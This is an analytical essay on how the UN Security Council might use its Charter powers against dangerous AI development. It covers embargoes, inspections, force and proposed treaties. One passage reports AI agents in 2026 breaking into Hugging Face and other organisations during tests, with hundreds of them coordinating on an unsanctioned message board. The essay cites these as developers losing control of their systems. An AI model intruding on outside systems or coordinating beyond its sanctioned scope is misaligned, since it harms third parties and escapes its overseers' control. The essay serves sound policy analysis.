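*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a 2026 report from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, lists the meaning of AI for Article 39 as one of five gaps in the Council's work and calls it "underdeveloped". The report is mostly about the use of AI in conflicts, for example to choose targets or spread disinformation. It points out that the Charter's drafters designed the Council for identifiable actors, but responsibility for an AI-enabled attack may be unclear. A company training a dangerous system is easier to identify, but the Council would have to act before the system had harmed anyone.

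The Charter does not forbid the Council from acting against dangerous AI development. The Council called Ebola a threat to peace although no government or armed group was behind it, and a draft resolution on climate change failed because of Russia's veto, not a court ruling. Article 39 also does not require an attack to be imminent, a condition that applies to states claiming self-defence.

Biological weapons would be the easiest basis for finding a threat to peace. In resolution 1540, the Council found that their spread is such a threat and required states to outlaw helping private groups make them. The resolution would probably already cover a company that knowingly sold a terrorist group an AI system for designing a virus. It is less clear whether it would cover a company that released a general-purpose system without adequate safeguards, but a new resolution could settle this.

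The Council could also point to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for users around the world. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

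These incidents are good evidence that leading developers can lose control of their systems, at least for a time, but they are a weaker basis for finding that international peace is at risk. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, and the United States could deal with the intrusion under its own law. The case would be stronger if agents damaged hospitals or power stations in another country and the developer's government refused to stop them. The Council could then treat the refusal as the threat, as it did with Libya after the Lockerbie bombing.

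Another possible basis is the danger of war between governments. Suppose a country seemed close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, and a rival threatened to bomb its data centres. The Council could find a threat to the peace without deciding whether the system would escape human control. When a state is developing the AI, this seems the safest legal basis, because members could agree that war was likely even if they disagreed about the science.

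### What could the Council order?

The Council gives orders to states, so it would have to reach private developers through their governments. It could do so with a law-making resolution like Resolution 1540. Such a resolution might require every state to license large training runs, report serious incidents, protect advanced systems from theft and prosecute anyone who evaded the rules. This is within the Council's powers if it may legislate, which some lawyers dispute. The resolution would have the most effect in the few countries with leading developers. Elsewhere, it would mainly stop companies from moving in to avoid stricter laws.

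A fixed technical limit would quickly become outdated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If the Council banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and the trend continued, in a little over four years a run one-hundredth that size could produce a system as capable as one trained at the limit today. Members would have to keep lowering the limit, and a permanent member could veto each change. The Council would also need to define the offences narrowly. Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, and some governments used the resulting laws against dissidents.

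The Council could instead use Article 41 to ban sales of AI chips to a particular country and freeze the assets of named companies. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a ban should be easier to enforce than one on oil or small arms. Smugglers could still bring in small batches, but Scher and colleagues estimate that training a leading system takes thousands of chips. Taiwan, which makes most of these chips, is not a UN member, although it already accepts nuclear inspections without having joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A chip ban would be more likely to slow a developer than to persuade it to stop. It would not remove chips already in the country, and freezing a large AI company's assets could cut off ordinary customers in many other countries.

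The Council could also order a country to admit inspectors, as it did with Iraq in 1991. It could probably create an AI inspectorate under Article 41, which it has already used to set up courts. Inspectors would count chips, measure the chips' electricity use and check what they were computing. But Iraq accepted inspections after losing a war, and even then the inspectors could not confirm that its unaccounted-for weapons had been destroyed. A trained AI system is also easier to hide than a missile, because somebody can copy it to another site before the inspectors arrive. Running the copy would still require suitable chips, which inspectors could look for.

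Finally, the Council could authorise states to disable a data centre by force under Article 42. Its authorisation would make the attack lawful, unlike Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor. Bombing could destroy chips that take years to replace, but not copies of the system held elsewhere or the developers' knowledge. It could also start a war, and if the target country had nuclear weapons, that danger might be greater than the one the Council was trying to prevent. After the dispute over whether NATO exceeded its 2011 mandate in Libya, members would have good reason to name the sites in the resolution and set an early expiry date.

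### How would the votes go?

If a country without a permanent seat wants to stop a company from training a dangerous system on its territory, it can close the data centre under its own law. It needs the Council only if the company moves its staff, chips or files abroad. The Council could then order other states to seize the equipment and freeze the company's money. With twelve votes in favour, the resolution would pass even if China, Russia and the United States abstained. Kratsios's objection to global governance would be harder to apply to a measure against one company that its own government wanted to stop. This kind of resolution is the most likely to pass, but it adds the least to what governments can already do.

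Now suppose the government supports the project and refuses to admit inspectors. Eleven members vote for a chip embargo, two abstain and two vote against. The embargo takes effect if both opponents are elected members, but fails if either is a permanent member. The American draft on Iran's panel of experts failed this way, by the same count, in September 2026.

The result would therefore depend heavily on which states backed the country. To train a leading system, a government would need a great many chips, and probably foreign investment. Its chip supplier might well be a permanent member with an interest in protecting it. If the supplier wanted the project to end, it could stop selling chips without a Council vote. A Council embargo would still help prevent other countries from replacing those sales.

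The Council might also act too slowly. It took about four years to impose sanctions over Iran's secret enrichment plant, whereas a training run lasts months. It acted much faster over Kuwait, when the permanent members agreed on what had happened. The permanent members could prepare by adopting a procedure like snapback, under which a chip ban would begin after an inspector reported a violation unless the Council voted to prevent it. They accepted such a procedure for Iran but have never agreed to be subject to one.

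The third possibility is that the dangerous developer is in the United States or China. That country could veto sanctions even if the other fourteen members voted for them. If it did, the General Assembly could only recommend restrictions.

The United States and China could vote for a resolution that also legally bound their own companies, and either government could cite it at home to justify restraining them. But if either country later broke the rules, it could veto any penalty. Each would therefore have to rely mainly on pressure outside the Council, such as withholding chips or minerals or resuming its own development.

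Neither country was proposing such a resolution in 2026, although they were discussing AI with each other. When Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House the day after the September meeting, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News. A disaster could change their positions quickly. The Council adopted resolution 1373 within three weeks of the September 11 attacks, but the flaws in that resolution are a good reason to draft an AI resolution before a disaster happens.

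### Treaties with a role for the Council

Several proposed treaties would ban the most dangerous AI development and give the Council or its permanent members a part in enforcing the ban. Andrea Miotti, then at the British AI company Conjecture, wrote one of the first, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). Governments would agree to ban AI systems above a computing limit and to tell the Security Council about anyone they suspect of building a highly dangerous one. The treaty does not specify what the Council should do with these reports, and it leaves enforcement to national governments and an international agency that they would negotiate later.

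The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. It has produced two more detailed texts: *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and the proposed agreement that Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, published the same year. Much of the wording is the same, but the two texts differ on who would be in charge.

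| Proposal | Who runs it | Can a permanent member of the Security Council block a decision? | The Security Council's role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti | Member governments, and later an agency | The text does not say | Receives reports of suspected dangerous development |
| If Anyone Builds It | A fifteen-member executive council, with five seats for the permanent members | No, because most decisions need only a majority | States normally appeal to it before using force |
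| Scher and colleagues | An executive council that starts with only the United States and China | Yes, if it sits on the executive council | States normally appeal to it before using force |

Article III of the *If Anyone Builds It* proposal creates an executive council with the same membership as the Security Council, but gives no member a veto. If all fifteen members voted, eight could approve an inspection of an American or Chinese data centre. This would be fairer than the Security Council's rule, but it is hard to see why either country would join. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must both agree to every new measure. That gives them more reason to join, but also lets either country block a finding by the executive council that it has broken the agreement.

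Both MIRI texts would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. The executive council could respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, making a country give up chips or calling for sanctions. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its executive council take serious cases to the Security Council, and say that the council they propose could do the same. This is probably the most practical way to combine a treaty with Chapter VII. The treaty body would supply inspectors and evidence, and the Security Council could turn its demands into orders for every state, including those that had not joined. The Security Council did something similar in 2013, when it gave binding force to the plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons.

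The MIRI texts' provisions on force have a weaker legal basis. They allow a member state to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of any country that is trying to build superintelligence, even one outside the treaty, if sanctions and other pressure fail. In an emergency, the member state may do so without trying anything else first. The texts justify this as self-defence under Article 51, but most lawyers reject preventive self-defence, and a treaty can't remove the rights of a country that never joined it. Without an imminent attack, lawful force against that country would need the Security Council's authorisation, which the MIRI texts treat as optional. In the annotations on the book's website, the authors admit they are "not well-versed in international law".

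Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop governments from protecting themselves, and that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. They also limit the targets, forbid annexation and require the attacker to say what would end the operation. These limits might make an attack less destructive, but the attacker would still decide for itself whether the evidence was good enough. In 2003 the United States and Britain judged the evidence about Iraq's weapons for themselves and were wrong.

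### Experts, inspectors and the leaders' advantage

One objection to using the Council is that its members are diplomats who know little about AI. NYU's report finds that they have no structured access to technical advice and could not currently agree to create a new body on AI. It recommends regular briefings and wider use of existing panels of experts. The Council can also borrow expertise, as it did from the International Atomic Energy Agency in Iraq, and can now consult a scientific panel of 40 members. But that panel assesses evidence and does not inspect data centres. Even good inspectors would need lasting political support, which the experts on Iran and North Korea lost.

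Inspectors' ability to detect forbidden development has also not been shown. Scher and colleagues propose a reasonable way to detect today's largest training runs, which need thousands of expensive, specialised chips and a lot of power. They want inspectors to monitor every cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors can visit the chips once they know where they are.

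Violations are harder to detect in research, since a few people can improve a training method without a large data centre. The authors would therefore ban some research and rely on interviews, informers and intelligence to discover violations. They believe their plan would have worked if governments had adopted it in 2025, but concede that new methods could make it less effective. Some tools for monitoring chips remotely are still at an early stage, so inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. A trial in a few willing countries would show whether the monitoring works before the Council made it compulsory.

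Another objection is that a ban would preserve the lead of countries that already have the best systems. Under the MIRI texts, companies could keep running existing systems that took more than 10²⁴ calculations to train, while everyone else could not train new ones on that scale. Only countries that joined could own large numbers of AI chips. Pakistan made a similar complaint about the nuclear powers in the debate on resolution 1540.

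Scher and colleagues answer that the leading countries would have to stop too, and that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The United States would lose the chance to extend its lead, but other countries would also lose the chance to catch up. The bargain would be fairer if it guaranteed those other countries access to safe systems, but Miotti's treaty only commits governments to work in good faith on sharing the benefits.

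Many governments already see AI rules this way. In November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly adopted a Russian draft resolution that supported wider access to AI for developing countries and opposed its monopolisation by a few states and companies. The text excluded military uses. CNews reports that 79 countries voted for it and 57 against, with 42 abstaining, and that Western governments opposed it. An Assembly recommendation on peace and security needs a two-thirds majority, and the same votes would fall twelve short, so the result was not a mandate for restricting AI. But it suggests what elected members of the Security Council might demand in return for supporting a ban. Any seven of them could block one, even if the United States and China agreed on the text.
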